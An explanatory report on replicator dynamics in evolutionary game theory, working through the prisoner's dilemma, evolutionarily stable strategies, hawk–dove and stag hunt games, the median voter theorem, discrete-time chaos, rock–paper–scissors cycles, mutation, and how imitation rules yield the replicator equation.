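# Replicator dynamics: how imitation changes strategies in repeated games and political competition

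## Games played by a population

Replicator dynamics are a mathematical model of how the mix of behaviours in a population changes. Each member follows some strategy and earns payoffs from meeting other members. Strategies that earn more than the average become more common, either because people copy those who do well or because successful animals leave more offspring. As a strategy spreads, it changes the opponents that everyone meets, and so changes what each strategy earns. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, treat this feedback loop as the whole subject of evolutionary game theory, the field the model belongs to. Biologists built the model in the 1970s to understand fights between animals. Economists later applied it to people and firms, whose strategies spread by imitation rather than reproduction.

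### A game and its equilibrium

A game here consists of players, the strategies open to each of them, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how well each player does under every combination of strategies. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematician Albert Tucker invented in 1950 for a seminar to psychologists at Stanford, according to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a Nobel seminar.

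Police hold two suspects in a bank robbery and question them separately. Each suspect can keep quiet, which game theorists call cooperating (with the other suspect), or testify against the other, which they call defecting. Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, counts the payoffs as years off the sentence:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
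| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

Each number is the row player's payoff, in years off the sentence. Defecting earns 5 rather than 3 if the other suspect cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects, so a suspect who cares only about their own sentence always defects. Two such suspects get one year off each, but they would have got three each if both had cooperated.

Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing strategy alone. A suspect who switches to silence while the other testifies drops from a payoff of 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either suspect can go from 3 to 5 by testifying. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one such equilibrium if players may also use mixed strategies, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities.

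### From one reasoning player to many who copy

So far, this report has described a single player who knows the payoffs and reasons out what to do. Nash called this "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation", and his 1950 dissertation also contains another, which he named mass action. In it, players are drawn from large populations and meet at random, over and over. They need not know the structure of the game or be capable of complicated reasoning, but they learn from experience which strategies do well. Nash argued that if each strategy is used at a steady frequency, experienced players will stick to strategies that do best against the prevailing mix, and that mix is an equilibrium. He left the passage out of his published papers, and the economist Jörgen Weibull told the 1994 seminar that it had remained largely unknown until recently.

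Nash's argument assumes a population whose behaviour has already settled. Determining whether it would settle, and where, requires a model of change over time.

*Evolutionary games on graphs*, by Szabó and Fáth, lists several strong simplifications behind the standard model. The population is very large, everyone faces the same payoffs, and opponents meet at random. Players also revise their strategies rarely compared with how often they play, so a revision reflects a strategy's average success rather than the luck of one encounter. Under these conditions, we can describe the population by its state, meaning the share of players using each strategy at a given moment, without tracking individuals.

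In the prisoner's dilemma, let a share *x* of the population cooperate. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability *x* and so earns 3*x* on average. A defector earns 5*x* + 1(1 − *x*), which is 1 + 4*x*. The defector is therefore ahead by 1 + *x*, whatever the state:

| Share cooperating | A cooperator earns | A defector earns | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
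| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |

If people copy those who earn more, defection spreads from any mixed starting point. As it spreads, everyone earns less, including the defectors, who did well only while there were cooperators to exploit. The average payoff falls until the population reaches the Nash equilibrium, which it does without anyone reasoning about the game.

### Evolutionarily stable strategies

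Biologists also came to study games in populations, starting from a puzzle about animals. Male snakes of many species wrestle for mates without using their fangs, and mule deer hold back from attacking a rival that has turned away. The accepted explanation was that restraint is good for the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, asked instead whether restraint benefits the individual animal. To answer this, they defined an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) as one that, once nearly everyone uses it, has a higher payoff than any rare alternative in the resulting mixture.

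To state this exactly, write E(I, J) for the payoff to strategy I when it meets strategy J. Then I is an ESS if, for every other strategy J, two conditions hold:

- the equilibrium condition: E(I, I) ≥ E(J, I);
- the stability condition: if E(I, I) = E(J, I), then E(I, J) > E(J, J).

While J is rare, almost every opponent plays I, so payoffs against I determine whether J spreads unless both strategies do equally well against I. If they do, the occasional meetings with J determine the outcome, and I must earn more against J than J earns against itself to keep J from spreading.

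Defection is evolutionarily stable. Against a defector, defection earns 1 and cooperation earns 0, so the equilibrium condition holds strictly and the stability condition is not needed. A mutant that cooperates with probability *q* earns 1 − *q* against defectors, which is also less than 1. Cooperation is not evolutionarily stable, because a defector among cooperators earns 5 while the cooperators earn 3.

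Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium when both players use it, but a Nash equilibrium can fail the stability condition, as one did in Maynard Smith and Price's own simulation. The simulation ran 2,000 contests for each pairing of five fighting strategies, with 60 points for a win and a loss of 100 for a serious injury. "Hawk", which always fights dangerously, averaged 80 points against the timid "Mouse" but lost 19.5 against another Hawk, so a population of Hawks would not be stable. "Retaliator" fights by convention and turns dangerous only if attacked. No strategy did better than Retaliator in a population of Retaliators, so the two biologists called it an ESS. But Mouse matched Retaliator's 29.0 points in that population, and both strategies also averaged 29.0 against Mouse, so Retaliator narrowly fails the formal definition given later in the same article.

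Because of this tie, Mouse can drift into a population of Retaliators, and its presence can give an advantage to another strategy, "Prober-Retaliator". A Prober-Retaliator occasionally launches a dangerous attack and keeps it up if the opponent does not hit back. It earns 26.9 against Retaliator, slightly less than the 29.0 Retaliator earns, but 56.7 against Mouse. With a share *m* of Mouse among the Retaliators, it averages 26.9 + 29.8*m*, which exceeds 29.0 when *m* is above 7%. Maynard Smith and Price found that Prober-Retaliator then replaces Retaliator as the main type.

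### From inheritance to imitation

An ESS can be checked from the payoffs alone, without describing how a population's strategies change over time. Taylor and Jonker (1978) modelled that change in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. They noted that a successful strategy could become more common because individuals switch to it or because parents pass it to their offspring, but they modelled only inheritance. Treating payoff as a rate of reproduction, they derived what is now called the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff.

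Taylor and Jonker also proved that, leaving aside degenerate cases, a population near an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) returns to it under the replicator dynamics. The reverse is not always true, as they showed with a three-strategy game in which the population settles at a state that is not an ESS. With only two strategies, the two notions of stability are equivalent.

Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund named the replicator equation in 1983. Sigmund (1984), in *A Survey of Replicator Equations*, takes the term "replicator" from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who used it for anything that makes copies of itself and comes in variants that differ in how many copies they leave. The term suited the equation, which researchers in several fields had reached independently. Geneticists had used a version of it since the 1930s to track the frequencies of gene variants, and chemists had found it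 in models of self-copying molecules before the origin of life. Sigmund expected it to be used in psychology and economics too.

Firms do not have offspring that inherit their prices, so economic and political uses of the replicator dynamics needed a mechanism other than inheritance. In Weibull's contribution to the 1994 seminar, individuals occasionally review their strategy and switch only among strategies already in use, according to how well these currently perform. The replicator dynamics are his prime example of this kind of adaptation. Payoffs can then be profits or votes, but applying the model requires evidence about how people imitate. Unlike an animal that inherits its strategy, a person may copy the most successful neighbour, the most common behaviour or nobody, and only some imitation rules produce the replicator equation.

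Weibull also pointed out that pure imitation cannot introduce a strategy that no one uses. A population made up entirely of cooperators would stay that way, even though each would get a higher payoff by defecting, because there is no defector to copy. So a population of imitators can settle in a state that is not a Nash equilibrium, and a single experimenter or mistake may be enough to move it out of that state.

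### Two candidates and the median voter

*Stability in Competition* (1929), by the economist Harold Hotelling, describes a contest in which the strategies are locations. Two sellers on one street end up side by side in the middle, although customers would have shorter walks if the shops stood apart. Hotelling thought politics worked the same way. In a passage quoted by the political scientist N.R. Miller, he wrote that competition between Republicans and Democrats "does not lead to a clear drawing of issues". Anthony Downs turned the idea into a theory of party competition in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Political scientists now call the result the median voter theorem, according to Hindmoor's *Anthony Downs and the Spatial Theory of Party Competition*.

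Suppose policy positions run along a line from 0 on the far left to 100 on the far right, with voters spread evenly along it and each backing the nearest candidate. If one candidate stands at 30 and the other at 60, the voters divide at the halfway point, 45, and the candidate at 60 wins with 55% of the vote. The loser can do far better by moving to 59, which wins everyone below 59.5. The rival's best reply is then to move to 58. These moves bring the pair closer to the centre and stop only when both stand at 50. A candidate who then moves alone to 54 gets 48% and loses.

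The median voter's position wins, not the average position. The median voter has as many voters to the left as to the right. If five voters are at 10, 20, 30, 80 and 90, the median is 30 and the average is 46. A candidate at 30 beats one at 46 by three votes to two, and also beats a candidate at any other position.

Both candidates standing at the median is a Nash equilibrium, like mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, because neither can gain by moving alone. It is the only equilibrium when voters fill the line without gaps. If the candidates stand apart, either gains votes by moving closer to the other, and if they stand together away from the median, either gains by moving towards it. The median is also an ESS. If many candidates are paired at random in elections, a median candidate gets half the votes against another median candidate, while a candidate at any other position gets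 less than half against a median candidate.

Hotelling's argument turned out to be weaker for shops than for political candidates. *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (d'Aspremont, Jaskold Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1979) showed that his conclusion about sellers crowding together does not follow from his own model. The problem arises because shops choose prices as well as locations, whereas candidates set no prices. The political version has a different weakness, since real parties often stay apart. It assumes two candidates who want only votes, a single line of issues, and voters who all turn out. *Downs and Two Party Convergence* (Grofman, 2004) reviewed the models that relax such assumptions and concluded that two-party competition pulls parties towards the centre, but that we should generally expect them not to meet there.

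### Two kinds of one-dimensional problem

The prisoner's dilemma and the election are both one-dimensional, but in different ways. The prisoner's dilemma has two strategies, so the share of cooperators determines the share of defectors. The population state is therefore a single number, which can only move up or down between 0 and 1.

In the election, the possible strategies form a line, and this report will call such a set a strategy line. If candidates could choose only whole-number positions from 0 to 100, describing the population state would take 100 separate shares (the 101st follows from the rest). With a true continuum, it takes a whole distribution. Candidates can also make small changes, such as moving from 50 to 50.1, whereas players choosing between silence and testimony have nothing in between unless they mix the two. We can therefore ask whether small steps lead a population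 towards a stable point or away from it, a question that doesn't arise with two separate strategies. *Evolutionary dynamics and stability in discrete and continuous games*, by Day and Taylor, shows that the usual ESS conditions for games with separate strategies are a special case of the conditions for continuous ones.

Maynard Smith and Price had already studied a game with a continuous line of strategies in 1973. In contests where neither animal can injure the other, whichever persists longer wins a prize that adds *v* to its fitness, and both lose fitness over the time the contest takes. A strategy is the amount of fitness an animal will lose before it gives up. No single amount is an ESS, because in a population that always stops at *m*, a mutant willing to go slightly further wins every time. The stable outcome is a spread of strategies along the whole line, in which the probability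 density of stopping at a loss of *x* is (1/*v*)e^(−*x*/*v*). An animal in that population wins half its contests, and its average loss of *v*/2 cancels its average winnings. Unlike Hotelling's candidates, who gather at one point, these animals can be stable only if they differ from one another or vary from contest to contest.

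## The replicator equation and its behaviour with two strategies

The replicator equation remains the most widely used equation in evolutionary game theory, according to Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*. For a game with *n* strategies, it is

*x*ᵢ′ = *x*ᵢ (*u*ᵢ − *ū*), for each strategy *i* from 1 to *n*.

Here *x*ᵢ is the share of the population using strategy *i*, and *x*ᵢ′ is the rate at which that share changes. The payoff *u*ᵢ is what strategy *i* earns on average in the current population. If individuals meet at random and *a*ᵢⱼ is the payoff to strategy *i* against strategy *j*, then *u*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + … + *a*ᵢₙ*x*ₙ. The average payoff of the population is *ū* = *x*₁*u*₁ + … + *x*ₙ*u*ₙ.

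The bracket is the strategy's growth rate. It is multiplied by *x*ᵢ, so a rare strategy spreads slowly even when it does well, because it has few users to copy or to leave offspring. If a strategy earns 0.5 more than average, its share grows by 5 percentage points per unit of time when 10% of the population use it, but by only half a point when 1% do. Other strategies lose what the successful ones gain, so the shares always add up to 1.

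Only differences between payoffs affect how the shares change. The ratio of two shares, *x*ᵢ/*x*ⱼ, grows at the rate *u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ because the average payoff cancels. Doubling all payoffs makes the population move twice as fast along the same path.

### Three kinds of game

With two strategies, A and B, one share describes the whole population. Let *x* be the share using A, and write the payoffs as follows:

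| | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| **A earns** | *a* | *b* |
| **B earns** | *c* | *d* |

Then *u*_A = *ax* + *b*(1 − *x*) and *u*_B = *cx* + *d*(1 − *x*). The average is *ū* = *xu*_A + (1 − *x*)*u*_B, so A's lead over the average is (1 − *x*)(*u*_A − *u*_B). Putting this into the replicator equation gives

*x*′ = *x*(1 − *x*)[(*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*)*x* + *b* − *d*].

The population stops changing when *x* is 0, when *x* is 1, or when the square bracket is zero, which happens at

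*x*\* = (*d* − *b*)/(*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*).

The square bracket is A's lead over B. It runs in a straight line from *b* − *d*, when nearly everyone uses B, to *a* − *c*, when nearly everyone uses A. Leaving ties aside, the signs at the two ends determine everything:

| Payoffs | Which strategy earns more | Where the population goes |
|---|---|---|
| *a* > *c* and *b* > *d* | A, in every state | Everyone uses A |
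| *a* < *c* and *b* < *d* | B, in every state | Everyone uses B |
| *a* < *c* and *b* > *d* | A when A is rare, B when A is common | A mixture with share *x*\* of A |
| *a* > *c* and *b* < *d* | A when A is common, B when A is rare | All A from above *x*\*, all B from below |

The prisoner's dilemma, with A as cooperation, belongs in the second row. The equation becomes *x*′ = −*x*(1 − *x*)(1 + *x*), which is negative for every mixed population. The formula for *x*\* gives −1, which is not a possible share.

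**Coexistence.** The hawk–dove game cuts the animal contests of the previous section down to two strategies. Two animals want a resource worth *V*. A Hawk fights for it and a Dove does not. Two Hawks share the resource and the cost of the fight, *C*, so each gets (*V* − *C*)/2. A Hawk takes everything from a Dove, and two Doves share without fighting. With *V* = 2 and *C* = 6, a Hawk earns −2 against a Hawk and 2 against a Dove, while a Dove earns 0 against a Hawk and 1 against a Dove. If *x* is the share of Hawks,

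*x*′ = *x*(1 − *x*)(1 − 3*x*),

and the interior rest point is 1/3, which is *V*/*C*. At 10% Hawks, a Hawk earns 1.6 and a Dove 0.9, so Hawks spread. At 60% Hawks, a Hawk loses 0.4 and a Dove gains 0.4, so Hawks decline. At one third, both earn 2/3. That is less than the 1 that each animal would earn if all were Doves, but a population of Doves cannot keep Hawks out.

The mixture is also evolutionarily stable, though Szabó and Fáth distinguish two cases. If each animal can choose at random, playing Hawk with probability 1/3 is an ESS. If genes fix each animal as a Hawk or a Dove, neither type is an ESS, but the population state with one third Hawks is stable.

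In the stag hunt, the strategy that takes over depends on the starting share of stag hunters. Two hunters can each go after a stag or a hare. They can catch the stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In the version that Miękisz uses, half a stag is worth 5, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. With *x* as the share of stag hunters, *x*′ = *x*(1 − *x*)(5*x* − 3). The rest point at *x* = 3/5 is unstable and separates the two basins of attraction. A population that starts with 55% stag hunters ends up hunting only hares, because stag hunters at first earn 2.75 on average and hare hunters earn 3. One that starts with 65% ends up hunting only stags.

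Everyone would be better off if all hunted stags, but hare hunting has the larger basin of attraction. When the population is evenly split, hare hunting has an expected payoff of 3 and stag hunting 2.5, so the share of stag hunters at which the two strategies do equally well must be above one half.

### Why every path converges

When a population has two strategies, its state is the share using one of them, and the replicator equation gives a single direction of movement for each share. A share that rises through 40% can therefore never fall back through 40%. Between two neighbouring rest points the direction never changes, so the share keeps rising or keeps falling without passing the next rest point. It must therefore approach a limit, where the rate of change has to be zero, so the limit is a rest point.

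The population approaches the rest point gradually and, in theory, never reaches it. In the hawk–dove example, once the distance from one third is small, it halves roughly every unit of time. This argument requires the state to be a single number that changes continuously, because a population that moves in jumps can skip over a rest point.

### When the population moves in steps

Suppose that payoffs are recalculated only at intervals of length δ. The simplest discrete version multiplies the rate of change by δ and adds the result to the present share:

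new *x* = *x* + δ*x*(1 − *x*)(*u*_A − *u*_B).

Short time steps make little difference to the dynamics. The textbook chapter *Replicator Dynamics* works through a hawk–dove game with a rest point at 50% Doves, using steps of 0.1. After ten steps, a population that starts with 60% Doves has 56.1%, and one that starts with 40% has 43.9%. Both continue towards 50%.

Long steps can change the outcome. In the hawk–dove game with *V* = 2 and *C* = 4, the rest point is again one half. If δ = 5 and the population starts at 28% Hawks, Hawks earn more than Doves, and the next step raises their share past one half to 72%. Doves then earn more, and the following step returns Hawks to 28%. The population can alternate between these states for ever, although the continuous equation converges to one half from every mixed starting point.

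Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, worked out when this happens in games where the two strategies coexist. They scaled payoffs so that the advantage of being the only A-player and the advantage of being the only B-player, *b* − *d* and *c* − *a*, add up to 1. If *p* is the share of A at the rest point, every mixed population converges as long as

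δ ≤ 2/[*p*(1 − *p*)].

This threshold is lowest, at 8, when *p* is one half. (The alternating hawk–dove population has advantages of 1 and 1, so its step of 5 counts as 10 on this scale.) A step above the threshold makes the rest point repel nearby states. If *p* is below 1/3 or above 2/3, however, such a step is impossible because it would push some shares below 0 or above 1. The game with *V* = 2 and *C* = 6 is exactly on the boundary, with a rest point of 1/3. Its threshold and longest possible step are both 9, so any shorter step leads to convergence.

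For *p* between about 0.44 and 0.56, long enough steps lead to chaos. With *p* = 0.45, the population converges for steps up to about 8.1, beyond which it alternates between two states. The pattern splits again at about 10.5, and at 12.5 there is a cycle of three states, which implies chaos in a one-dimensional system. Chaos here means that there is an uncountable set of starting states from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate. A small error in measuring the initial shares can then ruin a long-run forecast.

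How seriously to take this depends on what a step represents. If each player observes one other player per step and copies them with a probability of δ times the payoff gap, that probability can't exceed 1, so δ can be at most 2 on the same scale, far below the lowest threshold of 8. Reaching the threshold requires people to keep switching for a long time in response to outdated payoffs.

Falniowski and Mertikopoulos also studied a learning rule that multiplies each share by e^(δ*u*ᵢ) and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. The continuous equation gives the same result if payoffs are held fixed for a time δ. The rule has the same threshold, and long enough steps lead to chaos for every *p* except one half. In their biological version, which multiplies a strategy's share by (1 + δ*u*ᵢ)/(1 + δ*ū*), the population converges for steps of any length. Dividing by the population's total growth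 makes each change smaller, so a population below the rest point never jumps above it.

Large payoffs have the same effect as long steps, since the two are multiplied together. In *Chaos and unpredictability in evolutionary dynamics in discrete time*, Vilone, Robledo and Sánchez (2011) kept the step at 1 and raised two payoffs, *T* for defecting against a cooperator and *S* for cooperating with a defector. Mutual cooperation had a payoff of 1 and mutual defection a payoff of 0. As they increased *T* and *S* together, the population went from convergence to a cycle of two states, then four, then chaos. By the threshold above, the first change comes when both payoffs reach about 4.6. Researchers usually study games with *T* between 0 and 2 and *S* between −1 and 1, where Vilone and colleagues found only convergence.

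Old information can also prevent convergence in continuous time. Miękisz reports a result by Tao and Wang for populations that respond to payoffs after a delay. By their formula, the mixture of one third Hawks in the hawk–dove game with *V* = 2 and *C* = 6 is stable only if the delay is shorter than about 2.4 units of time. With longer delays, the population oscillates around this mixture.

### Results for any number of strategies

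Some properties of the two-strategy case hold in general. For a population state, a Nash equilibrium means that no strategy earns more than the ones in use. Hofbauer and Sigmund set out four results for the continuous equation, which together go by the name of the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory:

- Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.
- A strict Nash equilibrium, in which any player who changes alone does worse, attracts all nearby states.
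- A stable rest point, which nearby populations stay close to, is a Nash equilibrium.
- If a population starts with every strategy in use and converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium.

The converses of these results are all false, and two-strategy games give counterexamples to most of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of only cooperators is a rest point but not a Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the 3/5 mixture is a Nash equilibrium but is unstable. In the Hawk-Dove game, every mixed population converges to one third Hawks, but this is not a strict equilibrium because Hawk and Dove have the same payoff there.

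An ESS attracts nearby states, as Taylor and Jonker found. If the ESS uses every strategy with positive probability, it attracts all states in which every strategy is present. To see why, let *p*ᵢ be the probability with which the ESS uses strategy *i*. The sum of *p*ᵢ log *x*ᵢ over all strategies is highest when the population state matches the ESS. This sum grows at a rate equal to what a player using the ESS would earn in the current population, minus the population's average payoff. At every other state near the ESS this difference is positive, so the sum rises and the population moves towards the ESS. In the hawk–dove example the difference is 3(*x* − 1/3)², which is positive everywhere except at the ESS, *x* = 1/3.

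Not every attracting state is an ESS. Szabó and Fáth give a three-strategy game whose only ESS is for everyone to use the first strategy, but an even mixture of all three also attracts a region of starting states.

Strictly dominated strategies, which earn less than some alternative in every state, disappear if all strategies are present at the start. In the prisoner's dilemma, the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks at a rate of 1 + *x*, which is at least 1. A population that starts with 99% cooperators therefore falls below 1% cooperators within 9.2 units of time. Once a dominated strategy has gone, others may be dominated in the remaining game, and these disappear too. However, Hofbauer and Sigmund report that under many other imitation rules, dominated strategies can survive in some games.

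### Cycles in rock–paper–scissors

In rock–paper–scissors, let a win pay 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. What one player wins the other loses, so the average payoff is always zero and the equations are short. If *r*, *p* and *s* are the shares playing rock, paper and scissors,

*r*′ = *r*(*s* − *p*), *p*′ = *p*(*r* − *s*), *s*′ = *s*(*p* − *r*).

A strategy's share grows when the strategy it beats is more common than the one it loses to. The only Nash equilibrium, and the only rest point with all three strategies in use, is a share of one third for each. The three growth rates add up to zero, so the product *rps* never changes. At the rest point the product is 1/27, its highest possible value. A population that starts anywhere else has a smaller product, so it never reaches the rest point.

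If a population starts with 50% rock and 25% each of paper and scissors, paper spreads first because there is so much rock to beat, then scissors spreads, and then rock again. Each share keeps swinging between 19% and 50%, and the population repeatedly returns to its starting state. Over a full cycle, each strategy's average share is exactly one third, which is its equilibrium share, but the population is never at the equilibrium itself.

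The loops close only if a win adds exactly as much to a player's payoff as a loss subtracts. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, if a win adds more, the population spirals in towards one third playing each strategy. If it adds less, the population spirals outwards, with nearly everyone playing rock, then paper, then scissors.

Discrete time also disrupts the balance. In a step of length δ, the simplest version multiplies the three shares by 1 + δ(*s* − *p*), 1 + δ(*r* − *s*) and 1 + δ(*p* − *r*). These factors average 1, so when they are positive and unequal their product is less than 1. As a result, *rps* falls with every step, however short, and the population drifts outwards. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) describes the same contrast for two-player zero-sum games. Continuous paths keep a constant distance, suitably measured, from an equilibrium that uses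 every strategy, while simulated paths move away from it.

Similar cycles occur with four strategies. In *On Coexistence of Conservative Replicator Dynamics with Four Strategies*, Yin, Chen and Sinopoli (2026) studied games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They found that all four strategies survive exactly when the pattern of which strategy beats which contains a cycle and the payoff matrix has a determinant of zero. Under these conditions, every population with all four strategies either rests at an equilibrium or follows a closed loop. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that simulations of other four-strategy games show chaos even in continuous time.

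Changing the rule for adjusting strategies would not remove the problem. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe a family of games, each with a single equilibrium, for which no rule in a very broad class always leads to equilibrium. The class includes every rule that responds continuously to the payoffs and always moves the population towards a mix of strategies that does better against its current state.

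### Missing strategies and mutation

Like pure imitation, the replicator equation never introduces a missing strategy, because the factor *x*ᵢ makes the rate of change zero when a strategy's share is zero. A share that starts above zero can approach zero but never reaches it in finite time, whereas a real population of a few hundred people can lose all its cooperators.

The replicator–mutator equation adds errors or experiments. Let *Q*ⱼᵢ be the probability that the offspring of a *j*-player, or someone trying to copy one, ends up using strategy *i*. Then

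*x*ᵢ′ = (*x*₁*u*₁*Q*₁ᵢ + … + *x*ₙ*u*ₙ*Q*ₙᵢ) − *x*ᵢ*ū*.

Payoffs here count offspring or copies, so they cannot be negative. If every copy is faithful, the formula reduces to the replicator equation.

The chapter *Replicator Dynamics* includes a case in which 10% of the offspring of Hawks are Doves. Doves earn 2 against each other and 1 against a Hawk, while a Hawk earns 3 against a Dove and nothing against another Hawk. Without mutation, the population settles at 50% Doves. With mutation, the share of Doves, *x*, follows *x*′ = *x*(1 − *x*)(1.3 − 2*x*) and settles at 65%. This rest point is not a Nash equilibrium, because Hawks earn 1.95 there and Doves only 1.65. Hawks still do not spread, because a tenth of their offspring are Doves.

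Rare mutation moves the rest points less but removes some of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose 1% of the copies of each strategy turn into the other. A population of cooperators is then no longer at rest, because some copies become defectors, which spread. Defection takes over until only about 1% of the population cooperates. Cooperation doesn't disappear, because defectors keep producing cooperators by mistake.

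Hofbauer and Sigmund similarly add a small constant inflow of every strategy to prove that every game of this kind has a Nash equilibrium. With the inflow, there is always a rest point at which all strategies are present, and any limit of these rest points as the inflow shrinks to zero is a Nash equilibrium.

Mutation does not guarantee convergence either. Yin and colleagues cite earlier work in which replicator–mutator dynamics produce stable limit cycles, single loops that nearby populations approach. In rock–paper–scissors without mutation, the starting state determines which loop the population follows.

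## How copying the successful produces the equation

Taylor and Jonker obtained the replicator equation by treating payoffs as rates of reproduction. The equation also describes a population in which nobody reproduces but people sometimes copy someone who earned more. Deriving it this way requires an imitation rule, which determines when a player switches to the strategy of someone they have observed.

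The usual starting point is proportional imitation. *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sandholm, 2015) traces it to the physicist Dirk Helbing and the economist Karl Schlag. From time to time, each player compares their payoff with that of one other player, picked at random. If the other player earned more, the first player copies that player's strategy with a probability equal to the payoff gap times a constant, *r*. Otherwise they keep their own. The constant must be small enough that the probability never exceeds 1.

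### Counting the switches

Suppose each player reviews once per unit of time on average. Take two strategies, *i* and *j*, and let *i* earn more. A review moves someone from *j* to *i* if the reviewer uses *j* (probability *x*ⱼ), the observed player uses *i* (probability *x*ᵢ), and the reviewer then decides to copy (probability *r*(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ)). The flow from *j* to *i* is the product,

*r* *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ).

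When *i* earns more than *j*, nobody moves from *i* to *j*, because an *i*-player who looks at a *j*-player sees a lower payoff. If *j* earns more, people move from *i* to *j* instead, and the same expression, now negative, gives the net gain of *i*.

Adding up the net gains from every other strategy gives

*x*ᵢ′ = *r* *x*ᵢ[*x*₁(*u*ᵢ − *u*₁) + … + *x*ₙ(*u*ᵢ − *u*ₙ)].

The shares add up to 1, so the *u*ᵢ terms in the bracket add up to *u*ᵢ. The remaining terms add up to the population's average payoff, *ū*. Therefore

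*x*ᵢ′ = *r* *x*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ − *ū*),

which is the replicator equation with a constant in front that affects only the speed.

For example, suppose that 20% of players use a strategy with a payoff of 3, the rest use one with a payoff of 2, and *r* is 0.1. In 16% of reviews, a player with a payoff of 2 looks at a player with a payoff of 3, and one in ten of these reviewers copies the better strategy. Its share therefore rises at a rate of 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points per unit of time. The equation gives the same rate, since the average payoff is 2.2 and 0.1 × 0.2 × (3 − 2.2) = 0.016.

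### Comparing single payoffs

This derivation assumes that players compare the average payoffs of their strategies. But a player usually sees the result of only one of a neighbour's encounters, which may have been lucky. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) gives an elementary proof that the equation still holds when players compare single payoffs and copy only those who did better.

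In Fontanari's model, each member of a finite population plays one game against a random opponent. One player then compares payoffs with one other player and, if the other earned more, copies that player's strategy with a probability equal to the payoff gap divided by Δ, the largest possible gap. Fontanari adds up the probabilities of the ten ways in which a given player can be using strategy A after this step. For instance, the player may have used A and not been the one comparing payoffs, or may have used B, seen an A-player with a higher payoff and copied. As the population grows without limit, the share *x* of players using A changes at the rate *x*(1 − *x*)(*u*_A − *u*_B)/Δ, where *u*_A and *u*_B are average payoffs, although no player has observed an average.

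When two players compare payoffs, the probability that the second copies the first, minus the probability that the first copies the second, equals the first player's payoff minus the second's, divided by Δ. This holds whichever player earned more. Because the difference in probabilities is linear in the payoffs, luck averages out over many encounters, leaving the gap between the average payoffs, divided by Δ.

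In the hawk–dove game with *V* = 2 and *C* = 6, the largest payoff gap between a Hawk and a Dove is 3. When 60% of the population are Hawks, a Dove who looks at a Hawk has about a 21% chance of copying it, because some Hawks have just taken a resource from a Dove. A Hawk who looks at a Dove has a 48% chance of copying it. The difference is about 27 percentage points, which is the gap in average payoffs, 0.8, divided by 3.

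Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert published an earlier proof in 2005 that used average payoffs and allowed players to copy someone who did worse. Fontanari objects that if players compared averages, nobody would ever switch in some majority-voting games, because both strategies have the same average payoff even though individual payoffs differ. He calls his own proof non-rigorous. Schlag had already covered single payoffs rigorously in the 1990s, so the main advantage of Fontanari's proof is its simplicity.

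### Schlag's question

In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, Schlag (1996) asked what someone with very little information should do. In his model, people repeatedly choose from the same set of actions. Each action pays a random amount, and people know only that payoffs lie between a lowest value *m* and a highest value *M*. After each round, a person sees the action and payoff of one other person, forgets everything from earlier rounds, and chooses again.

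Schlag called a rule improving if it never lowers expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever the actions pay and whatever everyone is currently doing. The expected payoff is that of a newcomer who replaces a random member of the population and starts with that member's action. Even under an improving rule, a newcomer who starts with the best action may switch to a worse one.

The obvious candidate is to copy anyone who earned more, a rule that Schlag calls "imitate if better". Suppose one action always pays 3, and a risky action pays 4 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. The risky action pays 2.4 on average, so it is worse. But a safe player who looks at a risky player sees a 4 in 60% of cases and switches, whereas a risky player who looks at a safe player has earned nothing in only 40% of cases and switches then. If *x* is the share using the risky action,

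*x*′ = *x*(1 − *x*)(0.6 − 0.4).

The risky action spreads from 10% to 90% of the population in about 22 units of time. Eventually everyone earns 2.4 on average, although they could all have earned 3.

Under proportional imitation the risky action declines. Payoffs lie between 0 and 4, so let *r* be 1/4. A safe player who sees a risky player get 4 copies them with probability 1/4, and a risky player who got nothing copies a safe player with probability 3/4. The risky action yields 4 in 60% of cases and nothing in 40%, so the flows into and out of it are in the ratio 0.15 to 0.30. The difference, −0.15, is a quarter of the difference between the average payoffs, 2.4 − 3.

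"Imitate if better" can also drive out an action with a higher average payoff. Suppose the safe action pays 1 and the risky one pays 4 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The risky action averages 1.6 but loses 60% of the comparisons. The rule depends only on how often an action wins, not on the size of the win. Schlag found that the rule does no harm when luck affects all actions in the same way. If people could observe average payoffs, it would be the best rule available.

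### Why the probability must be proportional

Schlag's main theorem describes all improving rules. People who follow one either keep their own action or adopt the one they observed. Switching to any other action is risky because it might always give the minimum payoff.

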